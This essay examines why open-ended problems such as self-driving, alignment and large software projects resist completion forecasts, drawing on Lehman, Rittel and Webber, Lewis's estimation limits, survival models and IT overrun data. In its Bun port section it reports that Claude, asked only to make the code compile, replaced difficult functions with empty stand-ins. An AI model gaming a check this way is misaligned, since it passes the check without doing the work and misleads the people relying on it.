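# Why open-ended engineering problems resist completion forecasts, and what that means for AI alignment

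## Completion forecasts and open-ended problems

A completion forecast is a prediction of when people will finish a piece of work, given as a date or as probabilities over dates. We can hold a forecaster to it only if the work has a stopping rule, which is an agreed test of whether the work is done. For example, translating a program into a new programming language has a stopping rule if a thorough set of automatic tests for the program already exists, but there is no agreed test of whether a car can drive itself anywhere a person can drive.

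*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a translation job of this sort. Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, consisted of 535,496 lines in a language called Zig. Sumner estimated that a small team of engineers would need a full year to translate it into another language, Rust. Sumner works at Anthropic, the AI company that owns Bun, and instead had many copies of its model Claude do the work in parallel. Bun's tests contain about a million individual checks and do not depend on the language Bun is written in, so they applied equally to both versions. After 11 days, the Rust version passed them on all six types of machine that Bun supports. Willison (2026), a software developer, later found convincing signs of the new version in an ordinary installed copy of Anthropic's coding tool.

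A stopping rule lets people see how far off a forecast was, but it does not make the forecast accurate. Nobody needed to argue about whether the port was done, yet its completion date was still hard to predict. The one-year estimate was for human engineers, so the AI port does not clearly prove it wrong. However, Sumner also did not expect the AI attempt to work when it began.

Passing the test suite meant that the port was complete, but it didn't show how many bugs Bun still had. The team had run the same suite on every change to the Zig version, which still leaked memory and occasionally crashed. Those problems were Sumner's reason for leaving Zig. Compiling would have been an even weaker test, because when Sumner asked only for the code to compile, Claude began replacing the troublesome functions with empty stand-ins.

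Nobody has a test suite for driving anywhere. To write one, somebody would have to list every kind of road, weather and odd behaviour by other road users, and then show that the list was complete.

A trend forecast states what value a measured quantity will have at a given time. Metaculus, an online platform where thousands of people forecast public events and receive scores, has some questions about when an event will occur and others about what a quantity will be by a certain date, such as the average number of new US unemployment claims in July 2021 (it was 395,000). A trend forecast requires only that somebody take the measurement, while a completion forecast also requires agreement on which measurement, at what level, counts as finished. A forecaster can therefore predict accurately how a test score will rise and still have no idea when the underlying problem will be solved.

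In AI research, alignment means making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when nobody can check them. This goal is hard to test because it includes behavior that nobody can check, and hard to specify because it depends on what people intend. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) separates research on defining a system's purpose from research on verifying that the system works as specified. A team could finish verifying that a system meets its specification even though the specification is wrong.

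### Three ways for a problem to be open

A problem is open-ended if nobody can specify in advance the path to a solution, the list of required tasks, or the end state. Each of these unknowns undermines a completion forecast in a different way.

A mathematical conjecture has a clear goal, and only the path to it is open. Pierre de Fermat wrote down what became known as Fermat's last theorem around 1637, and for more than three centuries it was clear that a valid proof or a counterexample would settle it, but nobody knew the steps to either. Forecasters usually estimate the time remaining by multiplying the number of steps left by the time each one takes, but they can't count steps that nobody has identified. Progress may also be invisible until very late, because a single gap makes a proof invalid.

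Engineers know roughly how to make progress on self-driving cars. They find situations that the car handles badly, fix those, and drive some more. But more driving also turns up situations nobody had listed. The number of known cases rises along with the number solved, so "90 percent done" is a percentage of a total that keeps growing. Developers can shorten the list by restricting where and when the car may drive itself, which gives them a definite end point, but for a smaller problem.

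Other problems have an open end state, because people disagree about what counts as success or because the standard shifts during the work. "Fix the schools" is one such problem, since two people can agree on every fact about the schools and still disagree about whether anyone has fixed them.

Project managers have drawn a related distinction for decades. *Goals-and-methods matrix* (Turner and Cochrane, 1993) sorts projects by whether their goals and methods are well defined. This separates proving a conjecture (clear goal, unclear method) from school reform (unclear goal), but it has no obvious place for driving, where the goal and method are both fairly clear and the list of cases keeps growing. Alignment plausibly has an unclear goal, an unclear method and a growing list of cases, since researchers dispute even what a solution would be.

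### Lehman's S, P and E programs

Software engineers ran into the problem of the moving end state early. The computer scientist Meir Lehman began studying IBM's programming process in 1968, and in a 1980 paper he divided programs into three types by how they relate to the world outside the computer. *Lehman's SPE-classfication* (Expressions of Change, 2017) summarises the scheme and quotes the paper at length.

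A formal specification defines everything an S-type program has to do. Examples include programs that find the lowest common multiple of two whole numbers or place eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. An S-type program is correct if and only if it meets its specification. Programmers may later make it faster or more elegant, but they must not change its output for any input, so the job has a definite end.

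A P-type program gives an approximate solution to a real problem. Lehman's example is a program that plays chess. The rules are complete, and in theory a program could play perfectly by laying out every possible continuation of the game and choosing the move with the best guaranteed result. No computer can do this in practice because there are far too many continuations, so the programmer has to approximate, and people judge the program by how well it plays. Lehman is not quite consistent about how precisely the problem is defined. He treats it as exactly defined when he discusses chess, but elsewhere he writes that the problem statement for a P-type program "can now, in general, no longer be precise", a line the software writer Adrian Colyer quotes in a 2020 summary of *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution*.

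E-type programs mechanise some human activity and become embedded in it. Operating systems, stock trading and inventory management are all examples. Lehman had three reasons for holding that nobody ever finishes one:

- Writing the specification takes opinion and judgement, and once people use the program they find out what they should have asked for.
- The program changes its users. They acquire new habits and expectations, and then want something else from it.
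- The world that the program models changes for unrelated reasons, and a program that stays the same gets steadily worse at its job.

The second reason is the more interesting one for forecasting, because delivering the work creates more of it. In *Software Evolution*, Lehman and Ramil (2003) put this feedback at the centre of the theory. They write that developing, installing and using a system changes both the application and the setting in which it operates.

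This law has thin empirical support. Lehman's early data came from a single IBM operating system, with others added later, and Lehman and Ramil concede that a shortage of data limits the statistics. Critics also objected to using the word "laws" for something that depends on human decisions. But the argument from feedback doesn't need much data, because its only premise is that people respond to the tools they use. An E-type program can also be useful without ever being finished. It goes out in a series of releases, and people can forecast the date of each one.

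Two other points in Lehman's work are more hopeful. First, these endless programs grow fairly regularly. Lehman and Ramil report similar growth patterns across quite different systems, and suggest using models of those patterns to predict the future size and growth rate of programs that have no completion date. Second, according to Colyer's summary, Lehman held that engineers can always keep dividing a P-type or E-type system until every module is small enough to build as an S-type program. They may then treat each module as complete and correct "for the moment".

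Bun is an E-type program, with millions of downloads a month and a list of wanted features and fixes that will not run out. Sumner made porting it an S-type task by using its existing behaviour and tests as the specification. But Lehman also warned that an E-type program can be formally correct and useless. Finished modules make a finished system only if somebody has divided the problem correctly, and no module's own tests can show that.

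### Wicked problems

The best-known statement that some problems have no end comes from town planning. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), Rittel and Webber called social policy problems "wicked" and contrasted them with "tame" ones, such as solving an equation, analysing an unknown chemical compound or forcing checkmate in five moves. They listed ten properties of wicked problems, one of which is that they have no stopping rule.

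Rittel and Webber argue that nobody can fully describe a wicked problem before deciding how to solve it. If poverty, for example, means low income, the cause may lie in the national economy or in workers' skills. If the cause is skills, the problem is partly one of education, and the planner has to ask where the school system is failing. Each answer redefines the problem and points to a different remedy, so understanding the problem and solving it are one process, and no test shows when the planner has understood enough. The effects of any remedy also keep spreading through society with no natural end. A planner can therefore always do a little better by working longer, and stops for reasons outside the problem, when time, money or patience runs out.

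If work on a wicked problem ends when the money runs out, then a forecast of the end date is a forecast of how long the budget will last. It can be accurate without predicting whether the problem will be any better by then.

The philosophers Arrhenius and Roussos, in *The wicked, wicked problems*, object that the contrast rests on a caricature of science. Rittel and Webber took a simplified model of 1960s engineering, in which problems arrive well defined and algorithms solve them, and treated it as what scientists do. Real natural science has many problems that are hard to define and lack clear criteria for a solution. Arrhenius and Roussos add that the ten properties are so vague that, depending on the reading, either every social problem is wicked or almost none is. Turnbull and Hoppe (2019), in *Problematizing ‘wickedness’*, also reject the concept and argue that policy scholars had better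 concepts before 1973.

The objection is a good argument against "wicked" as a category, because calling a problem wicked explains little and can become an excuse for not measuring anything. The objection is much weaker against the narrower observation about stopping rules. If scientific problems can also lack clear criteria for a solution, then the missing stopping rule is more common than Rittel and Webber thought, and one has to check for it problem by problem. Tame problems can also take a long time to solve, as Fermat's last theorem did, even though it was tame in their sense all along.

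### How to judge a completion forecast

Judging a forecast requires resolution criteria, which specify in advance which outcomes will count as the event. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract. Two careful readers should be able to agree on what they are predicting and, afterwards, on whether it happened.

Given such criteria, a single outcome can prove a predicted date wrong, but a probability is harder to fault. Someone who gives a project a 10 percent chance of finishing by June may have been reasonable even if it finishes in May. Probabilities can be checked for calibration over many forecasts. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 80 percent of the events they gave an 80 percent chance will happen. This check requires many forecasts with known outcomes, which forecasters of one-off research programmes seldom have.

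A scoring rule assigns a number to each forecast, and some rules reward exaggeration. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule that scores forecasters by the probability they gave to whatever happened. If the question is whether a fair die will show a six, the honest forecast of about 17 percent scores 0.72 on average, while a forecast of 5 percent scores 0.80. A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best average score when they state what they believe. Metaculus bases its scores on one such rule, the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. A perfect forecast scores zero, and all others score below zero.

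| Stated chance of finishing by the deadline | Score if finished | Score if not finished |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 80% | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| 99% | −0.01 | −4.6 |
| 99.9% | −0.001 | −6.9 |

Raising the forecast probability of finishing on time from 99 to 99.9 percent adds almost nothing to the score if the work finishes on time and lowers it by a further 2.3 points if it does not. On this scale, announcing a completion date as a near certainty is a very bad bet unless the date really is nearly certain.

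Completion questions also have uneven timing. "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?" can resolve as yes on any day before the deadline, but as no only when 2030 arrives. If the score covered only the days up to resolution, forecasters could raise their scores by starting near 100 percent and lowering their forecasts later. Metaculus prevents this by averaging scores over the question's whole planned duration. Informal tallies don't make this correction, so halfway to a deadline, nearly all the cases they count as settled are completed projects, while the projects that will miss the deadline are still pending.

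All of this assumes that the question resolves. Metaculus once asked when SpaceX's Super Heavy booster would fly, with a range of dates ending on March 29, 2022. The booster had not flown by then, so the question resolved as "later than March 29, 2022", and anyone who had confidently named an earlier date got a bad score. Metaculus gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a poor question. Historians could know every fact about the country in some future year and still disagree about whether it had collapsed. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide for people who set forecasting questions, gives "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as an example of a term with too many meanings to use without further definition. "Alignment is solved" also has too many meanings to use in a forecasting question without defining it.

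Metaculus resolves a question as Ambiguous when the facts are too unclear, for instance because reports conflict, and annuls it when the facts are clear but the wording does not cover them. Neither kind of question receives a score, so someone can forecast the completion of undefined work for twenty years and have no track record. For its most important questions, Metaculus sometimes names a person or a small council in advance to decide the outcome, which guarantees a resolution but does not settle what the words mean.

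## What mathematics says about estimating unfinished work

Lewis (2001) argues in *Large Limits to Software Estimation* that no procedure can turn a description of what a program must do into a schedule, even if the description is exact and never changes. The argument uses a theorem about the lengths of computer programs.

Lewis, who wrote software for film studios, describes the origin of his idea in *Mathematical Limits to Software Estimation*, a supplement to the paper. In 1997, colleagues at the company then making *Shrek* introduced him to the Capability Maturity Model, a scheme for grading how well organisations manage software work. Its manifesto promised that in a mature organisation "schedules and budgets are based on historical performance and are realistic". Lewis had studied Kolmogorov complexity the year before, and after a couple of days he saw a conflict between it and the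 manifesto's promise.

### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of digits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million 1s has very low complexity because one line of code can print it. A million digits with no pattern have a complexity of about a million digits because the program has to contain the whole string. Switching to another programming language changes these lengths by at most a fixed amount, the size of a translator between the two languages, which is negligible for long strings.

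No program can compute the complexity of every string. Suppose one existed and was 10,000 bits long. With a few more lines, it could go through all possible strings in order, measure each one, and print the first whose complexity is above a million bits. The combined program might be 11,000 bits long, yet it would print a string that, by definition, no program shorter than a million bits can print. This is a contradiction, so the measuring program cannot exist.

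Brute force cannot reliably identify the shortest program that prints a given string. One could run every program shorter than the string and see which ones print it, but some programs never stop, and no general method distinguishes these from programs that are just slow. The search may therefore keep finding shorter programs without establishing whether the latest one is the shortest.

### From strings to schedules

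Lewis defines an objective estimate as one produced by a formal process, meaning a fixed procedure that independent people could follow and get the same answer. He assumes, as most computer scientists do, that any such procedure is an algorithm, even if people carry it out by hand. Under that assumption, the limits on algorithms also apply to objective estimates.

Most estimation methods calculate development time from a measure of the program's size, such as lines of code. Lewis cites a test by Chris Kemerer of four such models on 15 large projects, in which the errors ranged from 85 percent to over 700 percent of the actual figure, even though the projects were already completed. But Lewis thinks the more basic problem is that these methods require the size of a program that does not exist yet. He imagines a company whose average programmer finishes a set of exercises in 3.7 hours each.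 A customer asks it to bid for an operating system, and the company offers to deliver one in 3.7 hours. Its statistics are accurate, but they don't measure how much bigger an operating system is than an exercise.

Lewis moves from strings to software by treating a program's behaviour as a table that lists the right output for every input. The complexity of the job is the length of the shortest program that reproduces the table. The table itself gives an upper limit on that length, but the limit is useless because the table is so large. For a function that takes two 32-bit whole numbers, it has 2^64 rows, about 18 billion billion. The theorem rules out any general method for finding the true minimum.

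The last step, from size to time, requires only the weak assumption that programming speed has some limit. An estimate that ignores size will therefore be wrong whenever the program turns out to be larger than anyone could write in the estimated time. Lewis concludes that nobody can objectively predict development time.

Lewis also considers approximate estimates, which would be good enough for most managers. If an estimator were always within some fixed distance of the true complexity, its answer would leave only a fixed number of candidates, and a short extra note would be enough to pick out the exact value. But mathematicians have shown that for some strings the note would have to be longer than any limit set in advance, so no estimator has a fixed margin of error that holds for every program. Lewis is more tentative here and leaves open that an estimator could work for some class of programs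 or up to some size.

A complete specification helps less than one might hope. In the supplement, Lewis points out that if a specification determines the correct output for every input, a small program could find each output by searching through it. The specification must therefore contain roughly as much information as the shortest program that does the job. A team that has written such a specification has already done a good part of the work without an estimate.

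### Replies to Lewis

The most common reply is that a theorem about all possible programs matters little to a company that writes payroll systems. ShyK (2004) argues in *Software Sizing, Estimation and Function Points* that Lewis rules out a method that is right every time, whereas managers need one that gets close a reasonable percentage of the time. A reader objected below the post that "objective" does not mean "accurate". The reader interprets Lewis correctly, since a statistical estimate can follow a fixed procedure and still be inaccurate.

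Charles Connell published an analysis of the paper in January 2002. A commenter in Slashdot's *Are There Limits to Software Estimation?* (2002) quotes Connell's explanation that by an objective method Lewis means "a formal, mechanical method that does not rely on human intuition". The commenter took this to mean that estimating will always need intuition, as medicine and law do, and was not much troubled by it. Another commenter described a nine-year-old system of over six million lines whose team met its estimates well over 80 percent of the time. The designers judged how complex each change was, and a formula converted their judgements into hours. This is only one programmer's account, but it fits Lewis's argument because people provided the input that he thinks no formula can supply.

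Lewis accepts that a company asked to write the same program twice can estimate the second attempt objectively, and he gives porting old software to a new language as a common case. The Bun port is a modern example, and it shows that he conceded too much. Sumner knew the program's size to the line, but the experience that linked size to time came from human programmers and stopped applying when AI agents did the work.

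In the Slashdot discussion, a commenter who signs as "The Pim" makes the sharper objection that Lewis's argument would also rule out estimates people can make. A particle-by-particle description of how flour and eggs become a cake would be far more complex than any program, yet cooks know how long a cake takes because they think of the job as a few familiar steps they have carried out many times. Lewis would therefore have to show that new software is harder than other work to describe in terms of problems people have already solved, which The Pim suspects is true but the theorem doesn't prove.

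Others in the same discussion noticed that Lewis switches between the shortest possible program and the one a team actually writes. He cites experiments in which programs written in the same language to the same specification differed in size by a factor of ten. If so, even knowing the minimum size exactly would leave a wide range of possible actual sizes, and complexity would be only a rough guide to the schedule.

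Lewis's best example has a related weakness. In the supplement, Lewis challenges managers to say how long their team would need to write a program that solves the Goldbach conjecture, the claim that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. The request is precise, and nobody could have answered it in 2001. But the program only has to print "true" or "false", so one of two one-line programs is correct, and anyone could type both in a minute. All the time goes into finding out which one is correct, so how long the work takes has almost nothing to do with the length of the program.

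Lewis's conclusion doesn't depend on his argument about program length, so it holds even if Kolmogorov complexity is a poor measure of software. Suppose someone could calculate, for any statement, a guaranteed upper limit on how long it would take to find a proof if one exists. They could search for that long and, if they found nothing, conclude that no proof exists. But Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can determine whether a proof exists for every statement. So no method can calculate a guaranteed time limit for arbitrary problems.

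That result limits what a method can guarantee and has no bearing on how often it will be roughly right on the problems people really face. Theorems about whether anyone can verify alignment for every possible program have the same limitation. Estimates of finishing dates and finished sizes can be checked once the work is done, although Lewis worries that estimates of complexity cannot be, because the true value never becomes known. Shape of Code's *another nail for the coffin of past effort estimation research* (2021) compares estimated with actual lines of code for 2,692 tasks. The fitted curve is actual = 5.9 × estimated^0.72, so a 10-line estimate typically comes out at about 31 lines and a 1,000-line estimate at about 850. The actual sizes scatter very widely around the curve, so the estimates carried some information about size, but not much for any single task.

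Another Slashdot commenter imagined a function that took a description of the work and always returned the right effort. The commenter thought it would be of little use on most projects, because nobody has a full and correct description of the work. For open-ended problems, this seems a more serious obstacle than the theorem, which assumes the manager has a complete description from the start.

### What elapsed time can tell a forecaster

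A forecaster can predict how long a project will take from the durations of similar past projects, called a reference class, without estimating the project's size. Let S(t) be the share of projects in the class that are still unfinished after time t. If a project is unfinished at time t, its expected remaining time is the area under the curve S beyond t, divided by S(t). How that number changes as the project continues depends on the shape of the curve.

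Under an exponential distribution, unfinished work has the same chance of being finished in the next month, however long it has already taken. If the average completion time is four years, the probability that the work is still unfinished after t years is S(t) = e^(−t/4). The expected remaining time is four years on the first day, and it is still four years if the work is unfinished after a decade. This distribution would suit a search by random trial, in which failed attempts reveal nothing about where to look next.

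Under a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the total time follows a bell curve. Durations follow this distribution when they are the product of many independent factors. The expected remaining time falls at first, as it does for an ordinary job, but eventually grows. If the median is two years and the natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, the expected remaining time starts at 3.3 years, falls to 3.1 after six months, and then rises without limit.

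Under a power law, S(t) is proportional to 1/t^a beyond some starting point, where a is the survival exponent. The expected remaining time is t/(a − 1). With a = 1.5, the expected remaining time is four years after two years without success, and eight years after four.

| Years without success | Exponential (mean 4 years) | Lognormal (median 2 years) | Power law (a = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 more | 3.5 more | 4 more |
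| 4 | 4 | 4.4 | 8 |
| 8 | 4 | 5.9 | 16 |
| 16 | 4 | 8.6 | 32 |

In the power-law column, the expected wait at the two-year mark is four years, but the project has an even chance of finishing within another 14 months and only about a 19 percent chance of taking more than four more years. A few enormous delays pull the average up, a pattern called a fat tail. The 14-month median is more useful for judging when one project will probably be done, and the four-year average is more useful for budgeting across many such projects.

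The average remaining time also depends heavily on the exponent a. For a project that has already run two years, it is one more year if a = 3, two if a = 2, and twenty if a = 1.1. If a is 1 or below, the average is infinite, although the median is still finite. We need records of finished work to determine which exponents fit real projects.

The expected wait for a project can grow even if the project isn't getting harder. Suppose half of all projects are easy and take one year on average, while the other half are hard and take ten, and that each kind has a constant chance of finishing per unit of time. A new project has an expected duration of 5.5 years. If it is still running after two years, it is probably one of the hard ones (86 percent), and the expected remaining time has risen to 8.7 years. The estimate rises only because the forecaster has learned which kind of project it probably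 is. If difficulty instead varies continuously, with a suitable distribution, the same reasoning gives project durations a power-law tail.

All three models assume that the project resembles its reference class and that conditions stay the same, and they use no information except the time elapsed. In late 2025, a power law with a = 1.5 would have given the Riemann hypothesis about a 1 percent chance of being solved within a year. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that a mathematician working with an AI model proved it in November 2026, 167 years after Riemann posed it. One success does not refute a 1 percent forecast, but the formula could not account for AI having become good at mathematics.

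Telling the models apart requires the durations of many comparable projects, including those still running or cancelled. Counting only finished projects leaves out long ones, which makes the tail look thinner than it is. An exponential is a straight line on a chart of S(t) with a logarithmic vertical axis. When both axes are logarithmic, a power law is straight in its tail, while a lognormal keeps bending downwards.

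In practice the tail contains very few projects. Of 100 projects that have passed the two-year mark, the models in the table predict that 61, 49 and 35 will be unfinished at year four. That difference is visible, but an analyst can adjust each model's parameters to fit the early years better. By year 16 the models predict about three, four and four unfinished projects. A difference of one project is too small to show which model is right, yet the expected remaining time for the projects still unfinished then ranges from four years to 32.

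An expected wait also assumes that the work will end. If there is even a 1 percent chance that a problem has no solution, the expected time to solve it is infinite under all three models. The chance of success by a given date is still meaningful, so it is safer to forecast for open-ended problems.

### When finishing tasks reveals more tasks

None of these curves explains why a project runs long. One cause that matters in open-ended work is that the list of tasks grows during the work, as when test drives reveal new situations that a self-driving car must handle. The following model illustrates this with invented numbers.

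Suppose each finished task reveals m new ones on average. One starting task leads to m more, those lead to m² more, and so on. The expected total per starting task is 1 + m + m² + …, which equals 1/(1 − m) if m is below 1. At m = 0.5 the total is 2, and at m = 0.9 it is 10. At m = 1 or above, the sum is infinite.

A team that starts with ten tasks and has m = 0.9 should therefore expect to do 100 in total. Each finished task removes one item from the list and adds an average of 0.9, so after 50 tasks about five remain open. Its progress report will then show 50 of about 55 known tasks finished, or 91 percent, but the team should expect to do about 50 more.

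Work can be certain to end even when its expected total is infinite. Suppose each task reveals either two new ones or none. If the chances are equal, then m = 1 and the list is certain to run out eventually, but the total number of tasks has a power-law tail with an exponent of 0.5, which makes its average infinite. If the chance of two new tasks is 55 percent, then m = 1.1, and the list has an 82 percent chance of ever running out if it starts with one task, but only a 13 percent chance if it starts with ten.

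Small errors in m, the average number of new tasks each finished task reveals, matter most when m is close to 1, since going from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the expected total. A team that had finished 200 tasks and logged 180 new ones would estimate m at 0.9. If each task reveals either two new tasks or none, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.76 to 1.04. Even after 200 finished tasks, the expected total per starting task could therefore be anywhere from about four to infinite.

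The model assumes that m stays constant, that tasks reveal new ones independently of each other, and that all tasks take about equally long. In real projects, m could rise or fall. It should fall in a fixed setting as the team runs out of surprises, but Lehman's feedback, in which users who receive a program start to want more from it, would keep it up. A team could find out how m changes by recording when each new task appeared and which finished task exposed it, then calculating m for each quarter. A count of open tasks cannot replace this record, because it also falls when the team hires more people or stops looking for problems.

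## What the records of finished software projects show

The overrun ratio is a project's actual cost or duration divided by the estimate. A ratio of 1.0 means the estimate was exact, and a project that cost 30 percent more than planned has a ratio of 1.3.

In *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation*, Jørgensen (2014) puts the average overrun of software projects at around 30 percent and finds that estimates have hardly become more accurate since the 1980s. In *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, Moløkken and Jørgensen compared ten surveys from 1984 to 2002. In most of them, 60 to 80 percent of projects ran over budget or over schedule, and the average overrun was 30 to 40 percent. These survey figures are rough because none of the surveys used a random sample, response rates were between 22 and 51 percent, and many of the answers came from managers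 describing their own projects.

The best-known survey, the 1994 Chaos Report by the consultancy Standish Group, reported much worse results, with an average cost overrun of 89 percent. Moløkken and Jørgensen asked Standish several times how it had chosen its projects, but it refused to say, calling the details business secrets. Its questionnaire also seems to have had no option for projects that came in under plan, so respondents had to enter them as "less than 20% overrun". Later Chaos Reports show a dramatic improvement in the industry. Jørgensen thinks this is probably because Standish began with too many troubled projects and later picked a more representative set.

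Projects can overrun even when the estimators are good. Jørgensen finds that underestimation is common when developers bid against each other for work, and absent or even reversed when a company builds software for itself. If five firms each made an unbiased estimate of the same job, the client would still tend to hire one whose estimate was too low.

However, a firm that pays for its own overruns can't bid too low for long. Shape of Code's *Analysis of Cost Performance Index for 338 projects* (2022) covers fixed-price work by Adesso, a German software company. The budgeted value of the work averaged 1.02 times what Adesso spent on it, or 0.96 times if longer projects count for more. Adesso was close to budget on average, although individual projects varied a lot.

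### Most projects finish near budget and a few cost many times more

A few projects account for most of the total overrun, so an average overrun of 30 percent doesn't mean that a typical project runs 30 percent over. Slides from Simula, the Norwegian institute where Jørgensen works, describe a typical distribution in which the worst fifth of overruns make up 80 percent of all overspending.

To find the shape of this distribution, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues collected records of 5,392 IT projects completed between 2002 and 2014 for *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022). They asked 367 firms for data, and 29 agreed. Those 29 provided records of 2,739 projects at 872 firms, because some were suppliers and consultancies with many clients. Freedom of information requests to the US government produced another 2,653. For 4,677 projects, they had both the actual cost and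 the estimate in the final business case, which management had used to decide to go ahead.

The median ratio of final cost to budget was 1.0, the mean was 1.8, and the maximum was about 280. The maximum came from a small job customising office workflows, which was budgeted at $1,500 and finally cost $425,000. *Author's clarification*, a one-page note by Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2023), adds that 1,870 projects went over budget and 495 cost more than double their budget. The original article gives the second group as 26.5 percent, but that is its share of the projects that went over budget, and its share of all projects is 10.6 percent.

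Only 40 percent of these projects went over budget, compared with 60 to 80 percent in the surveys, yet the average overrun was 80 percent instead of 30 or 40 percent. Small surveys can easily miss the extreme cases that raise the average. The curve fitted to these data implies that about one project in 77 costs more than ten times its budget. If so, a survey of 50 projects has an even chance of including none of them.

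The median of 1.0 is harder to interpret, because a cost ratio doesn't measure what the project delivered. Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2012), in *Overspend?*, studied 1,355 public-sector IT projects and also found that the typical one was on budget, although it took 24 percent longer than planned. But they report that about half of the projects had their budgets cut, by 75 percent on average. Some of the projects in the 2022 data that cost less than planned may also have been scaled back. The project with the lowest ratio, 0.0014, spent about a seven-hundredth of its budget and probably didn't deliver what was planned.

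### The power-law fit

Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that a power law describes the ratios above 2.0. They give the density, which is the relative frequency of projects at each ratio x, as

f(x) = 0.65 × (x/2)^−2.3, for x above 2.

The density exponent of 2.3 corresponds to a survival exponent of 1.3 (*a* in the discussion of remaining time above). The share of projects with a ratio above x is therefore proportional to 1/x^1.3, so each time x doubles, the share falls to about 41 percent of its previous value. According to the fit, about 200 of the 495 projects that cost more than twice their budgets would exceed four times their budgets, and about 80 would exceed eight times. Above a ratio of 10, there are more projects than the fit implies.

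Flyvbjerg and colleagues then tested whether a lognormal would fit as well as the power law. Two goodness-of-fit tests on the tail gave p-values of 0.18 and 0.27 for the power law, which are compatible with it, and 0.02 and 0.03 for the lognormal, which are evidence against it. A direct comparison of likelihoods also favoured the power law, but it included every project over budget, and almost three-quarters of those cost less than twice their budgets. It therefore mostly measures how well the curves fit ordinary overruns. The goodness-of-fit tests are better evidence about the tail, but they cover a few hundred projects at most.

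The fat tail could also come from mixing different kinds of projects, some much more variable than others. Flyvbjerg and colleagues split the data by size, type and source, and found similar tails in every group, which makes simple versions of this explanation less likely.

Under the fit, a project that has already cost twice its budget has an expected final cost of 2 × 1.3/0.3, or about 8.7 times the budget, although it has an even chance of finishing below 3.4 times. Some of the possible overruns that raise the average are larger than any on record. If no project could exceed a ratio of 280, the expected final cost would be 6.7 times the budget.

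The raw figures support the same conclusion without the fit. For all 4,677 projects to average 1.8, the 495 that more than doubled must have averaged at least five times their budgets. The exact multiple is much less certain. When the researchers resampled their data, the density exponent averaged 2.35 with a standard deviation of 0.2. With the threshold kept at 2, exponents one standard deviation above and below that average give expected final costs of about 6 and 15 times the budget.

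Schedule overruns matter more for completion forecasts than cost overruns do, and they have a thinner tail. For the 962 projects with data on time, the density exponent was 3.3, so the survival exponent was 2.3. With that exponent, a project that has already taken twice as long as planned has an expected total duration of about 3.5 times the plan.

All of these figures describe finished projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues left out cancelled projects because organisations rarely record their final performance, and they argue that including them would make the figures worse. They also suspect that the firms willing to share records manage their projects better than most. The missing cancellations matter more for forecasting an open-ended problem, because without them the data can't show how likely a project is to finish.

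### Chain reactions between components

Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that extreme overruns happen because the parts of an IT system depend on each other. Changing one part may require changes to the parts connected to it, and those changes can spread through the system.

They tested whether this could produce a power law by simulating a project with 300 components, each with a planned cost of one unit. About half had no links. Most of the others had between one and five, one had 25, and one had 75. In each run, the computer picked a component at random and gave it an overrun of between 0.1 and 280 units, with every size equally likely. The same overrun then spread to every component linked to it, then to the components linked to those, and so on until the chain ended. Over 5,000 runs, the total costs had a power-law tail with a density exponent of 2.5, fairly close to the 2.3 in the real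 data.

The match is weaker than it looks. The simulated tail begins at a ratio of about 29, and the real one at 2. The researchers also took the largest possible component overrun from the largest project overrun in their data, and built in two components with far more links than the rest. They based the uneven links on studies of real IT systems, but had no records of overruns spreading from one component to another. Like the earlier model of tasks that reveal more tasks, the simulation offers a plausible cause, in this case chain reactions, but doesn't establish that it produced the overruns in the data.

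### Whether IT projects have an average overrun

*The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2025), by Flyvbjerg and four colleagues, compares IT with 22 other types of project and concludes that only IT has a tail so fat that its mean cost ratio is infinite. Percival's *When IT Projects Go Wild* summarises the numbers. The data cover 11,011 projects, 5,360 of them in IT, and the tail exponent for IT is 0.92. Only 41 percent of IT projects went over budget, against 97 percent of nuclear power projects and every Olympic Games. But the 18 percent of IT projects that went more than 50 percent over budget had an average overrun of 453 percent.

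Most of the difference between the 2022 article's exponent of 2.3 and the 2025 article's 0.92 is notation. The 2022 article reports the density exponent, and the 2025 article reports the survival exponent, which is lower by one for the same distribution. The 2022 figure is therefore 1.3 as a survival exponent. The mean is infinite when the survival exponent is 1 or less.

| Data | Exponent as published | Survival exponent | Mean under the fit |
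|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, cost ratios above 2 | 2.3 | 1.3 | Finite |
| 2022, cost, starting points from 7.1 to 18.8 | Below 2 | Below 1 | Infinite |
| 2022, schedule ratios above 1.08 | 3.3 | 2.3 | Finite |
| 2025, IT cost | 0.92 | 0.92 | Infinite |

The real disagreement is therefore between the estimates of 1.3 and 0.92. The same disagreement appears within the 2022 article. Its best overall fit has a finite mean, but the fits that start further out in the tail do not. Flyvbjerg and colleagues conclude from those tail fits that the average IT overrun does not exist.

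That conclusion goes further than the data can support. Whether a mean exists depends on how often ratios far larger than any in the sample occur, and no sample can settle this. Actual overruns are also bounded, because sponsors eventually run out of money or patience. Still, averages from such data are unstable and tend to rise as researchers add projects. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011), in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*, found an average cost overrun of 27 percent in 1,471 projects, while the average in the 2022 data was 80 percent. The two samples may differ in other ways, but a jump like this is unsurprising when the distribution has a fat tail.

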